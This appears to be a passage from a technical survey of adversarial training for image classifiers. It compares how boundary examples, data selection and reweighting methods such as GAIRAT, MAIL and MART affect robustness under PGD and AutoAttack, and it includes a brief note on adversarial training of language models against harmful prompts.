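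Huang and colleagues follow a method in which the generator learns only from the original dataset. For CIFAR-10, the millions of extra images all derive from the same 50,000 photographs, so they are not fresh, independent examples like those in the Gaussian model. They may help partly because the network sees each image only once or a few times and has little chance to memorise it. That explanation would be consistent with the views of both the critics of hard examples and the supporters of diversity.

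### Why more data does not refute concentration

Adding images at random also adds boundary examples. Suppose only a tenth of all images matter for robustness. A dataset of 50,000 then has 5,000 useful images, and a million more of the same kind bring the total to 105,000. Robust accuracy would rise even if the other 900,000 new images contributed nothing. More data helps a support vector machine in the same way, by placing more points near the true boundary. The scaling results show that more data improves robustness, but not whether all of the added images contribute.

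*Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?* (2025) suggests that much of the extra data may be unnecessary. It improved ordinary training by generating images only for the part of the dataset that a network is slow to learn, whereas earlier methods typically generated 10 to 30 times as many images as the original dataset contained. The experiment measured clean accuracy, so it doesn't show that generating images for only part of the dataset would also work for robustness.

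The other experiment does concern resistance to attack, though in language models. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) describes training a model on generated prompts that ask for harmful answers. For each type of harmful request, one run used the 16 of 1,000 generated prompts that were most likely to draw the harmful answer from the model, and another used the 16 least likely. At equal rates of compliance with requests, the best prompts gave 78% robustness and the worst gave 39%. Even a single good prompt per request gave 46%. The choice of data mattered, but the worst prompts failed even against an undefended model, so the comparison is mostly between working and failed attacks. Comparing the best 16 with a random 16 would show how much careful selection adds.

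For images, the most useful experiment would compare training on a large generated set, on only the images in that set near the decision boundary, and on a random subset of the same size as the near-boundary one. If the near-boundary subset produced as much robustness as the full set and more than the random subset, that would show that robustness comes mainly from examples near the boundary, even for the methods that seem to depend most on the amount of data. If the full set produced more robustness than either subset, that would show that images farther from the boundary also contribute to robustness.

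The scaling results are also compatible with the redundancy that Losch and colleagues found. Attacking 50,000 images instead of 25,000 added 2.7 points, so the additional images still helped. Going from 50,000 images to 50 million doubles the data about ten times, and even small gains from each doubling would add up.

### Does every example contain robust features?

The view that robustness comes from across the dataset would have a simple basis if every image contained robust features. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, study a model with this property. Each example consists of P patches, like small squares of a photograph. Class y has a robust feature u_y and a non-robust feature v_y, and each patch contains one of them plus noise ξ:

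$$x_p=\alpha_p u_y+\xi_p\quad\text{or}\quad x_p=\beta_p v_y+\xi_p$$

The robust feature is much stronger than the non-robust one (α is well above β) but appears in fewer patches of each image. This is what Li and Li mean when they call robust features "sparse"; they don't mean that few images contain them. In their simulation, every example has one robust patch and 15 non-robust ones.

The simulation's numbers also show why ordinary training doesn't produce a robust network. Early in training, a feature's growth depends on the sum of the cubes of its strengths. With α = 2 and β = 1, this is 2³ = 8 for the robust feature and 15 × 1³ = 15 for the non-robust one, so the network learns the non-robust feature first and soon has little loss left to reduce. Adversarial training starts the same way, but once the network relies on the non-robust feature, an attack of size 1.2 can cancel that feature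 completely, and it stops growing. The attack can only reduce the robust feature from 2 to 0.8, so the robust feature keeps growing and eventually dominates. Li and Li prove that a two-layer network reaches nearly perfect robust accuracy this way, although their proof covers only a one-step attack.

They also measured both kinds of feature in real images, using a reconstruction method similar to that of Ilyas and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network classified 91.79% of images correctly from their non-robust features and 61.26% from their robust ones. After adversarial training, the figures were 10.88% and 67.88%, so training mainly reduced the network's reliance on non-robust features. If those features are common across the dataset, attacks on almost any varied set of images could train the network not to rely on them, which may be why random subsets work so well.

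Li and Li's proof gives little reason to prefer the diversity view to the boundary view, because it assumes that every example contains its class's robust feature. Lee and colleagues assume the opposite for hard examples and reach the opposite conclusion about their value. The examples in Li and Li's model also differ mainly by noise, so a selection rule has no unusual images to find or avoid.

The model also conflicts with a result from Losch and colleagues. In the model, each class has its own robust and non-robust features, at right angles to those of every other class. Training with attacks only on cat images should then give a network almost no robustness to attacks on truck images, but it gave 53% robust accuracy on them. To explain this, a theory would need features that several classes share.

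## How near the boundary an example must be to count

Some studies that seem to disagree about boundary examples define them differently. Hua and colleagues count every correctly classified image that an attack with the full perturbation budget can push over the boundary. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues count only the images that an attack can push over with a tenth of the budget. Training without attacks on the larger group ruined robustness, but training without attacks on the smaller group made almost no difference. Both results could be correct if the images that matter most lie at middle distances from the boundary, but the difference in group size could also explain them.

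### Weakening the attack on the nearest images

As a baseline, Wang, Ye and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 passes, using PGD with a budget of 8/255 and leaving misclassified images unperturbed. They then defined a boundary example as a correctly classified image that the model misclassifies after an attack of at most 0.8/255. In some runs, they cut the perturbation on these images to 0.8/255 or to zero and attacked the other correctly classified images in full. In other runs, they did the reverse.

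Reducing the perturbation on the boundary images improved clean accuracy and left robustness almost unchanged, but the same reductions on the non-boundary images badly damaged robustness. Wang, Ye and colleagues argue that an image so close to the boundary no longer shows a learnable pattern after a full-strength attack. On this view, fitting it complicates the boundary without helping the model resist attacks on new images.

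The paper shows these results only as curves and doesn't report how many images were in each group, but its accuracy numbers allow a rough estimate. Its standard adversarially trained ResNet-18 had 82.92% clean accuracy and 46.74% under AutoAttack, so about 36% of test images were correctly classified but had margins below 8/255. If those margins were evenly distributed, about 3.6% of all test images would be correctly classified and within 0.8/255 of the boundary, and about 79% would be correctly classified but farther away, making the non-boundary group about 22 times larger. The true ratio could be quite different, since the experiment grouped training images rather than test images and margins may not be evenly distributed, but the non-boundary group is almost certainly much larger.

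Because the groups are so unequal in size, redundancy alone could produce both results. Robust accuracy fell by only 2.7 points when Losch and colleagues left a random half of CIFAR-10 unattacked, although they used a different kind of budget. Sparing any 4% or so of the images should therefore hardly matter. Weakening the attack on the non-boundary images is a much bigger change, because it leaves only about 4% of the images under full attack, less than half as many as Losch and colleagues needed to reach three quarters of full robustness.

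The boundary images may also have gone only briefly without full attacks. RAAT, the training method that Wang, Ye and colleagues built on this experiment, regroups images using the current model. If the experiment did the same, an image 0.5/255 from the boundary had to move only 0.3/255 farther away before the full attack resumed. In Hua and colleagues' test, by contrast, an image left the unattacked group only once it could withstand the full attack, so the network never trained on a successful attack against a correctly classified image.

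RAAT attacks boundary images with a tenth of the budget and adds a term that makes the model's outputs change more evenly between versions of the same image. On CIFAR-10, it reached 83.69% clean accuracy and 47.94% under AutoAttack, gains of 0.8 and 1.2 points over standard adversarial training. According to Wang, Ye and colleagues, the weaker attack improved both kinds of accuracy even without the extra term.

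However, that gain may come at least partly from weaker attacks on misclassified images rather than from the boundary images, as the critics of hard examples would expect. As written, RAAT's loss function uses the weak attack whenever the model misclassifies the weakly attacked copy. This includes nearly every image that the model misclassifies without an attack, whereas standard adversarial training attacks those images at full strength.

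### Six images under different definitions

An invented example makes the definitions easier to compare. The budget is 8/255. The model misclassifies one of six images and correctly classifies the other five, which lie 0.5/255, 3/255, 7/255, 12/255 and 30/255 from the boundary.

The comparison includes GAIRAT, which counts the PGD steps needed to make the model misclassify an example, and *MMA Training*, which sets a separate budget for each correctly classified image based on its margin. Each GAIRAT step is 2/255 and goes straight towards the boundary.

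| Method | Misclassified | 0.5 | 3 | 7 | 12 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BulletTrain | Outlier | Boundary | Boundary | Boundary | Robust | Robust |
| RAAT | Misclassified | Boundary | Non-boundary | Non-boundary | Non-boundary | Non-boundary |
| MART | Misclassified | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| GAIRAT | 0 steps | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | Never | Never |
| MMA | No attack | Budget near 0.5 | Budget near 3 | Budget near 7 | Budget near 12 | Budget near 30 |

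BulletTrain and RAAT treat the images at 3 and 7 differently. Hua and colleagues withheld attacks from the images at 0.5, 3 and 7, and robust accuracy stayed below 40%. Sparing the images at 12 and 30 instead lowered robust accuracy by only 1.4 points. Wang, Ye and colleagues weakened attacks only for the image at 0.5 and found almost no loss. Together, these results suggest that robustness is learned mainly from the images at 3 and 7, but this is only an inference, because one experiment used MNIST and the other CIFAR-10, and neither tested the middle distances separately.

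The linear model that explains why attacks make hard images harder also gives some reason to expect this pattern. If the logit margin grows by s for each unit of distance d from the boundary, an attack of size ε increases an example's influence on the update by

$$g(d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{s(d-\epsilon)}}-\frac{1}{1+e^{sd}}$$

This increase is largest at d = ε/2, halfway between the boundary and the limit of the attack. Closer to the boundary, the example already has a lot of influence without an attack. Farther away, it has little influence even with one. For s = 0.5 and ε = 8, the increases are:

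| Distance from the boundary | Influence without an attack | Influence with an attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 on the wrong side | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 7 | 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| 12 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 30 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The image at 0.5 still gains almost three quarters as much influence as the one at 3, so the model doesn't explain why attacking the nearest images would make no difference. A better explanation is that there are few of them. Influence also doesn't measure usefulness, because a mislabelled image can have a lot of influence and do harm.

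The two experiments could be connected by a series of runs that leave every correctly classified image within a set distance of the decision boundary unperturbed, with the distance increasing from 0.8/255 to 8/255. The shortest distance would reproduce Wang, Ye and colleagues' test with no perturbation on boundary images, and the longest would reproduce Hua and colleagues' test. For each distance, a control run would leave the same number of randomly chosen images unperturbed. If robustness fell sharply at middle distances but not in the control runs, the images at those distances would matter for more than their number.

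Wang, Ye and colleagues varied the cutoff and report that a suitable value improves both clean and robust accuracy. In RAAT, however, the cutoff also sets the strength of the weakened attack. Raising it puts more images in the boundary group and strengthens the attack on them, until at 8/255 every image receives the full attack. The results therefore can't show at what distance attacks become necessary.

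### Scores that don't measure distance

The six distances aren't enough to work out which images count as hard by accumulated error or entropy. Lee and colleagues add up an image's errors over many passes, so their score depends on the model's past answers as well as its current one. Two images could both be 3/255 from the boundary after 100 passes but have error rates of 60% and 5%, if the model misclassified one in the first 60 passes and the other only in the first five. An image that the model has only just started to misclassify is on the wrong side of the boundary but could still have a low error rate.

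An image farther from the decision boundary can have higher prediction entropy than one closer to it. If a model gives two classes a probability of 0.5 each, the image lies exactly on the boundary, and its entropy is about 0.69. Another image might have a probability of 0.4 for the correct class and about 0.067 for each of the other nine. The correct class is six times as likely as any other, but the entropy is 1.99, so selection by entropy would pick this image first. Losch and colleagues also averaged entropy over the whole of ordinary training, which makes the score an even worse measure of current distance from the boundary.

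The logit margin is a better guide, at least for models that have finished adversarial training. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) compared it with distance to the boundary in input space for 10,000 test images and a range of robust models, mostly from RobustBench. They estimated the distances with FAB, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack. To check the estimates, they compared the share of images that were correctly classified and more than 8/255 from the boundary with robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The average difference was 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100.

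The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between logit margin and distance to the decision boundary was as high as 0.86. Kendall's τ is the share of image pairs that have the same order on both measures minus the share that have opposite orders. With no ties, a value of 0.86 means that 93% of pairs have the same order on both. Asante and colleagues proved that the logit margin can be badly misleading in principle, but it wasn't misleading in most of these robust models.

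Even a smooth model does not guarantee agreement this high. If the logit margin can change by at most L per unit of distance, an image at distance d from the boundary has a margin of at most Ld, but the margin can be much smaller. With L = 1, images at distances 3 and 7 could have margins of 2.5 and 1, so the closer image would have the larger margin.

The correlation was weaker for two CIFAR-10 models, both trained with methods that try to increase margins directly. Two models are limited evidence, but they suggest that the logit margin could be a less reliable measure of distance from the boundary when training treats images according to that distance. Ngnawé and colleagues also tested only finished models on test images, whereas a selection method has to rank training images while the model is still changing. A high correlation over all distances also doesn't guarantee that the logit margin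 can identify the few images within 0.8/255 of the boundary.

Similar robust accuracy doesn't show that two scores select the same images. Losch and colleagues' three measures could have given similar results because the training images are redundant, even if the selected sets had little in common. The share of images that two sets have in common would measure their agreement directly.

### Fixed groups and changing groups

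A ranking of examples made with an ordinary network can become outdated during adversarial training. By Hua and colleagues' definition, nearly every image that an ordinary network classifies correctly is a boundary example. In Wang, Ye and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-18, only about 36% of the test images were boundary examples, so many images must leave that group during training.

Fixed and updated groups also test different claims. Leaving out a fixed group tests whether particular images need attacks at any time, and leaving out an updated group tests whether images need attacks while they belong to it. Suppose an image is 7/255 from the boundary and repeated attacks during training move it to 9/255. BulletTrain would then put it in the robust group and could stop attacking it. If later updates brought it back to 7.5/255, the attacks would resume. With a list fixed at the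 start, the image would be attacked either throughout training or never.

Most published measurements of how examples move during training are group totals. On MNIST, Hua and colleagues found that the share of robust examples rose during training while the share of outliers fell. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) counts the images in five groups after every training pass. Correctly classified images form two groups, depending on whether the attack succeeds, and misclassified images form three, depending on how the model responds to their attacked copies.

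The totals show only the minimum number of images that moved. If the boundary group shrinks from 13,000 images to 12,000, at least 1,000 left, but many more may have left and been replaced. Even if the total stays at 13,000, every image may have been replaced. The persistence claim is about whether individual images stay in the group, and Mickisch and colleagues' evidence of slow turnover comes only from ordinary training. Recording each image's group after every pass of adversarial training would show how many boundary examples stay in their group, and for how long.

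### Leaving misclassified images unperturbed

The difference between fixed and changing groups may also explain why two studies got conflicting results on misclassified images. Hua and colleagues left these outliers unperturbed on MNIST without losing robustness. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) found that doing the same on CIFAR-10 drastically reduced robustness, which led them to develop MART.

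Wang, Zou and colleagues first trained an eight-layer network with PGD-10 and a budget of 8/255. It misclassified 13% of the unaltered training images, or about 6,500. These images formed one group, and an equal number of correctly classified images formed another. The researchers then retrained the network several times, treating one group differently in each run and attacking all other images with PGD-10. The tests used a 20-step PGD attack.

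| Change to one group | Misclassified group | Correctly classified group |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | Robustness fell drastically | Robustness fell slightly |
| A one-step attack instead of ten steps | Almost no change | Robustness tended to fall |
| An extra penalty when an attack changes the model's output | Robustness improved significantly | Robustness improved less |

The published results show these differences only as curves, without exact figures. Equal group sizes make the experiment stronger than Wang, Ye and colleagues' comparison, because a difference in size can't explain the results. But the groups probably differed in class balance. Lee and colleagues found that hard images are mainly animals, so leaving the misclassified group unattacked may have removed attacks mostly from a few difficult classes.

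The grouping rule is probably a more important difference from BulletTrain. Wang, Zou and colleagues chose their misclassified images once, using a finished network, and left them unperturbed throughout retraining. The new network could learn to classify many of these images correctly, particularly since it saw only the originals. Such an image might end up 3/255 from the boundary and still not be attacked, whereas BulletTrain would regroup it as a boundary example and attack it. The fixed group may therefore have contained many of the images that are most valuable according to the boundary hypothesis.

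Unperturbed hard images could also make the model less robust on other images. If their robust features are weak, the network can fit them most easily with non-robust features, which may then affect its answers elsewhere. Attacking the hard images during training would make those features less useful. This would explain why a one-step attack was enough, since it was less precise than PGD but could still use the full budget of 8/255. In Wang, Ye and colleagues' experiment, the weakened attack had only a tenth of the budget.

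Losch and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Attacking the easiest images first, which leaves the hardest ones unperturbed, gave clearly worse robustness than attacking a random set. Attacking a random half of the images reduced robustness only slightly, even though it leaves about half of the hard ones unperturbed. Attacking only some of the hard images may therefore be enough.

It would also explain how Lee and colleagues raised robust accuracy by removing hard images. Wang, Zou and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing a small share of the training images did not reduce robustness, and conclude that misclassified images are an exception. Their own experiment doesn't show this, because they only stopped attacking the misclassified images. The images and their labels stayed in training, where they could still lead the network to rely on non-robust features.

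Some evidence suggests that fixed groups can't explain the whole conflict. *Improving the Certified Robustness of Neural Networks via Consistency Regularization* (2020) selected correctly classified and misclassified CIFAR-10 images dynamically during training and still found that the misclassified ones had a strong influence. However, it measured certified robustness and used a training method considerably different from PGD training.

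Other methods also change how they treat misclassified images as the model learns. The instance-adaptive method described in *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training* (2021) trains on unaltered misclassified images and attacked versions of correctly classified ones. *A3T* (2022) goes further and alters misclassified images to lower their loss, on the view that nearby examples of other classes prevent the model from fitting these images.

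MMA also leaves misclassified images unperturbed. In a comparison by Wang, Ye and colleagues, its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack was 37.20%, compared with 49.89% for a version of standard adversarial training that averages the network's parameters over time. But MMA also changes the budget for every correctly classified image, so the comparison doesn't show which change caused the difference.

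BulletTrain's results with MART are harder to reconcile with the importance of misclassified images. For each image, MART adds this term to the loss:

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)$$

Here x′ is the attacked copy of x, p(x) gives the model's class probabilities, and p_y(x) is the probability of the correct class. KL measures how much the model's probabilities differ between the original and the attacked copy. An image receives a weight of 0.8 if the model gives its correct class a 20% probability, and 0.1 if that probability is 90%, so the term mainly affects misclassified and uncertain images.

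BulletTrain leaves outliers unperturbed, so x′ equals x and MART's extra KL term is zero for the misclassified images it was designed to help. Robust accuracy under PGD nevertheless rose by about 1.3 points. The term still applied to uncertain images on the correct side of the boundary, and MART may get most of its benefit from those.

MART's advantage may depend on which attack is used to test it. In the comparison by Wang, Ye and colleagues, a ResNet-18 trained with MART on CIFAR-10 reached 53.61% accuracy under PGD-10, compared with 51.81% for standard adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, the figures were 46.70% and 46.74%. On the larger network they tested, MART gained 2.7 points under PGD-10 and none under AutoAttack. Wang, Zou and colleagues saw an improvement when they added the penalty to misclassified images, but they tested it only with PGD, so it might also disappear under a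 stronger attack.

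## Whether weighting boundary examples more heavily gives real robustness

If a network learns most of its robustness from boundary examples, weighting them more heavily in the training loss should make it more robust. GAIRAT and MAIL do this, and both clearly beat standard adversarial training under PGD attacks. Under AutoAttack, GAIRAT does far worse than standard adversarial training, and only one version of MAIL still does better.

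### From attack steps to weights

GAIRAT attacks each training image with K steps of PGD. Before each step, it checks whether the model still classifies the image correctly, and κ is the number of times it does. An image that the model misclassifies from the start has κ = 0. An image that withstands the whole attack has κ = K, but so does one that only the last step pushes over the boundary. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* turns the count into a weight:

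$$w=\tfrac12\Big[1+\tanh\Big(\lambda+5\Big(1-\frac{2\kappa}{K}\Big)\Big)\Big]$$

The main experiments use K = 10 and λ = 0, while several others use λ = −1, which shifts weight further towards the images nearest the boundary.

| Count κ out of 10 | Weight with λ = 0 | Weight with λ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99995 | 0.9997 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.000006 |

GAIRAT then divides each weight by the batch average. If half the images in a batch have a count of 0 and half have a count of 10, the final weights with λ = 0 are about 2 and 0.0001. An image that withstands the attack, including its label, therefore has almost no effect on that update. Misclassified images, which BulletTrain leaves unperturbed, get the largest weight.

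The weights apply only after a burn-in period, which is the first 60 of 120 training passes in the main experiments. On CIFAR-10, a wide network trained this way reached 57.81% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 51.96% for standard adversarial training. Clean accuracy fell by only 1.2 points.

### A margin instead of a count

To avoid the weaknesses of the step count, Wang, Liu and colleagues based MAIL on the probabilistic margin (PM) of the attacked image x′:

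$$\mathrm{PM}=p_y(x')-\max_{j\ne y}p_j(x'),\qquad w=\frac{1}{1+e^{\gamma(\mathrm{PM}-\beta)}}$$

Here γ controls how sharply the weight falls as the margin grows, and β is the margin at which the weight is one half. MAIL also rescales the weights so that they average one.

The two main versions use very different settings. MAIL-AT, which modifies standard adversarial training, has γ = 10 and β = −0.5. An attacked image with a margin of −0.8 gets a weight of 0.95, one exactly on the boundary gets 0.007, and one with a margin of 0.8 gets about 0.000002. Most of the weight therefore goes to images that the model gets confidently wrong under attack. MAIL-TRADES has γ = 2 and β = 0, so the weights at −0.8 and 0.8 are 0.83 and 0.17, which differ only by a factor of about five. It applies these weights only to the TRADES penalty and leaves the loss on unaltered images unweighted.

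### PGD and AutoAttack on the same models

Wang, Liu and colleagues tested all these methods on CIFAR-10 with two networks, ResNet-18 and the larger WRN-32-10. They used a 100-step PGD attack and AutoAttack, and averaged the results over five runs.

| Training | ResNet-18, PGD | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WRN-32-10, PGD | WRN-32-10, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 48.91% | 44.90% | 49.43% | 48.46% |
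| GAIRAT | 54.81% | 33.35% | 58.74% | 40.30% |
| MAIL-AT | 55.25% | 44.22% | 58.86% | 47.10% |
| TRADES | 52.66% | 48.10% | 54.88% | 53.40% |
| MAIL-TRADES | 53.68% | 50.60% | 57.40% | 53.90% |

On ResNet-18, GAIRAT scores 5.9 points higher than standard adversarial training under PGD but 11.6 points lower under AutoAttack. Another table in the same paper lists GAIRAT at 36.32% under AutoAttack, which is still far below standard adversarial training. MAIL-AT gains 6 to 9 points under PGD but also does slightly worse than standard adversarial training under AutoAttack. Only MAIL-TRADES keeps an advantage under AutoAttack. It beats TRADES by 2.5 points on the smaller network and 0.5 on the larger, but its clean accuracy is about 2 points lower on both.

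The GAIRAT paper reports one AutoAttack result, for a version trained with 500,000 extra images. That version reached 59.64% accuracy, compared with 59.53% for the same method without the weights. Unlike in ordinary GAIRAT, images with a low weight still contributed to its training, through copies altered by a different attack.

### Attacks that rescale the logits

Soon after GAIRAT was published, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) revealed the problem with it in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*. They changed PGD only by multiplying the model's logits by a constant before computing the loss. This changes the gradient that PGD follows but not the model's answers, because the same class still has the highest score.

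Raising the attack's constant from 1 (ordinary PGD) to 10 lowered GAIRAT's robust accuracy from 53.76% to 43.89%. The same change weakened the attack on a standard adversarially trained model, whose measured accuracy rose from 46.73% to 52.61%. Among constants from 0.01 to 100, 10 was the most damaging for GAIRAT and 1 was the most damaging for the standard model. Under the strongest attack on each, GAIRAT was about 3 percentage points less robust than the standard adversarially trained model.

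Taking more PGD steps did not reveal the weakness. Hitaj and colleagues note that even 200 very small steps barely reduced GAIRAT's accuracy, which they attribute to gradient masking. They argue that rescaling restores the missing gradients.

### How PGD comes to overstate robustness

A result from *MMA Training* suggests a more specific explanation. PGD usually tries to raise the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient with respect to the image is

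$$\nabla_x L=(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x\Big[\log\sum_{j\ne y}e^{z_j}-z_y\Big]$$

Here z_j is the logit of class j, and y is the correct class. The factor 1 − p_y vanishes when a model is extremely confident. If the model is unsure, the gradient has a reasonable size but may point in an unhelpful direction. Following it raises the logits of all the wrong classes at once, each in proportion to e^(z_j), although the attack needs only one of them to exceed the logit of the correct class.

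For example, suppose the correct class has a logit of 1.0, its closest rival has 0.8, and eight other classes have 0.3. The closest rival then gets 17% of the total weight among the wrong classes, so most of the gradient goes towards raising the logits of classes that are unlikely to overtake the correct one. Multiplying all the logits by ten raises the rival's share to 95%. PGD discards the gradient's size, so the attack gets stronger because the gradient's direction changes.

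GAIRAT models probably do have small gaps between their logits. Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues compared these gaps, called logit margins, on attacked CIFAR-10 training images in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022). Standard adversarial training produced two groups of images, one with small margins and one with large. Methods that emphasise boundary examples, including GAIRAT and MAIL, produced a single group with margins near zero. They reduced the margins of easy images without increasing those of images near the boundary.

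A simplified model helps explain this. If training could move one image's logits freely, its margin under cross-entropy would eventually be about log(Cwt), where C is the number of classes, w is the image's weight and t is training time. Doubling the weight adds only 0.7 to the margin, but cutting it from 1 to 0.0001 can subtract as much as 9.2. In a real network, the burn-in period and the other images also affect the margin, but the asymmetry remains. GAIRAT's weights average one, so it can remove almost all the weight from many images but can't raise the others' weights by much.

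These findings suggest a sequence that would make PGD increasingly misleading:

1. PGD fails to fool the model on an image, so GAIRAT gives the image a weight near zero, even if a different attack would have succeeded.
2. The network has little reason to maintain the image's margin, which shrinks.
3. With the logits closer together, PGD divides its effort among more classes and fails on more images.
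4. The test uses PGD too, so measured robustness rises while an attack aimed at the closest rival becomes more effective.

The sequence as a whole is an inference, but the results of Wang, Liu and colleagues fit it. On ResNet-18, a version of PGD that adapts its step size but keeps the cross-entropy loss reduced GAIRAT's accuracy only from 54.81% to 50.95%. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which targets the gap between the correct class and its closest rival, reduced it to 39.86%. Changing the loss therefore lowered accuracy much more than changing the optimisation did.

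AutoAttack avoids the scaling problem with a loss that Croce and Hein call the difference of logits ratio:

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{j\ne y}z_j}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

The denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. In the example above, the loss is −0.2/0.7, or about −0.29, and it stays the same when all the logits are ten times larger.

### Reasons for doing the opposite

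GAIRAT attacks every image with the full budget and then gives more weight to those nearest the boundary. MMA instead gives the nearest images the smallest perturbations, because training with a budget larger than an image's margin (its distance from the boundary) may not increase that margin. If an image is 3/255 from the boundary and the budget is 8/255, the attacked copy may lie well beyond the boundary, and reducing the loss there need not move the nearest part of the boundary away from the image. *MMA Training* shows that adversarial training raises a lower bound on the margin when the budget is smaller than the margin, but only an upper bound when the budget is larger.

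MMA therefore trains on a point as close as possible to the boundary. It runs PGD to find a direction, then searches along that direction for the point where the model's answer changes. Reducing the loss there with a suitable step size increases the margin, so the image is perturbed more next time. Once the margin passes a set maximum, the image no longer contributes to the loss.

MMA's poor result under AutoAttack may have a similar cause to GAIRAT's. If PGD misses the nearest part of the boundary, MMA overestimates the margin and trains on the wrong point. MMA's argument about bounds could still be correct.

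Helper-based adversarial training (HAT) is another method, which aims to keep margins from growing too large. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli say in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-off* that adversarial training increases the margin more than necessary in some directions, which reduces clean accuracy. HAT adds a second altered copy of each image. *HALO* (2025) describes this copy as x + 2δ, where x is the original image and δ is the attack's perturbation. Its label is whatever an ordinary, non-robust model predicts for x + δ. If that model classifies an attacked image of a cat as a dog, HAT trains the new network to classify x + δ as "cat" but x + 2δ as "dog".

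HAT's accuracy drops much less under AutoAttack. *Revisiting the Trade-off between Accuracy and Robustness via Weight Distribution of Filters* (2023) lists a ResNet-18 trained with HAT at 84.90% clean accuracy, 52.02% under PGD and 49.08% under AutoAttack. Both GAIRAT and HAT reduce the margins of easy images, but HAT still trains on every image at the full perturbation budget, so it limits the margin beyond that distance without reducing protection within it.

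### Different treatment for accuracy and robustness

Ge, Li and colleagues recommend almost the opposite of GAIRAT in *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training*. For each training image, they keep a running average of the probability the model assigns to the correct class under attack. They call the 30% of images with the lowest averages accuracy-crucial and the 30% with the highest averages robustness-crucial.

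They then trained a network with TRADES on CIFAR-10 and, after the 50th pass, changed the loss for one group of images at a time. TRADES has separate loss terms for clean accuracy and robustness, so they could adjust each one. Putting more weight on clean accuracy for the accuracy-crucial images improved test accuracy but caused severe robust overfitting. Reducing the robustness penalty on the accuracy-crucial images gained more clean accuracy per point of robustness lost than reducing it on the robustness-crucial images. Increasing the penalty worked better on the robustness-crucial images.

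However, Ge and colleagues raised the penalty from 6 to 8 for the accuracy-crucial images but from 6 to 18 for the robustness-crucial ones, because these easier images needed a larger change to produce a comparable effect. Easy images may still offer a better trade-off. The researchers also never isolated the middle 40%, which probably includes many boundary examples.

Their method gives each image a penalty that rises with its average. For training with multi-step attacks, they report better combinations of accuracy and robustness, but only under 20-step PGD. They used AutoAttack to evaluate single-step training, where the method varies the size of the attack step instead of the penalty. Adding the method to GradAlign, which stabilises single-step training, raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 38.41% to 40.58% on CIFAR-10 and from 17.03% to 17.38% on CIFAR-100. This is evidence that attacking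 easy images more strongly and hard ones more weakly can improve robustness, at least in single-step training.

Other results on emphasising difficult images are mixed. In 2026, Lee and colleagues reported that reducing the weight of hard images gained 1.4 points under an attack comparable to AutoAttack. MART instead gives extra weight to misclassified images. Kanai and colleagues cite tests in which MART was less robust than standard adversarial training under AutoAttack or rescaled logits. But Wang, Liu and colleagues measured 48.40% accuracy for MART and 44.90% for standard adversarial training under AutoAttack on ResNet-18. MART also adds a margin term to the loss for every image, so the extra weight may not explain that gain.

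### What a failed method shows

GAIRAT's failure counts against a strong form of the hypothesis, that images which withstand the attack are unnecessary late in training. If they were, removing almost all their weight should have done little harm. But MAIL-AT also gives most of these images very little weight and lost only about 1 point under AutoAttack, so the low weights can't fully explain GAIRAT's loss of 8 to 12 points.

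Part of the difference may come from how the weights respond to small margins. When the model becomes less confident, MAIL's probabilistic margins move towards zero and its weights become more equal. MAIL-AT gives an image with a margin of −0.1 only about seven times the weight of one with a margin of 0.1. But GAIRAT gives an image with a count of 5 about 11,000 times the weight of one with a count of 10, even if their margins are almost the same. This would make GAIRAT more sensitive to PGD's mistakes.

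Both methods give their largest weights to images that the model misclassifies, so any harm from weighting those images heavily could hide a benefit from weighting boundary examples. A fairer test would keep the weight of misclassified images at one and raise only the weights of boundary examples.

The choice of loss may also be at fault. Kanai and colleagues keep cross-entropy for most images but switch to a one-vs-the-rest loss for those with small logit margins. This loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

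$$L_{\mathrm{OVR}}=\log(1+e^{-z_y})+\sum_{j\ne y}\log(1+e^{z_j})$$

In their simplified model, the logit margin eventually becomes twice as large as under cross-entropy, whatever the weights. They report higher accuracy under AutoAttack than standard adversarial training, GAIRAT, MAIL, MART and MMA achieve. So a focus on small-margin images can coincide with better robustness under a strong attack. But this supports the proximity claim only if the new loss also helps more on those images than on an equal number of random ones.

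MAIL-TRADES is the best evidence in favour of reweighting itself, but its main comparison also lacks a run that assigns the same weights to random images. Its robustness gain over TRADES came with lower clean accuracy, and TRADES can already exchange clean accuracy for robustness by adjusting its penalty.

### Checks for a claimed improvement

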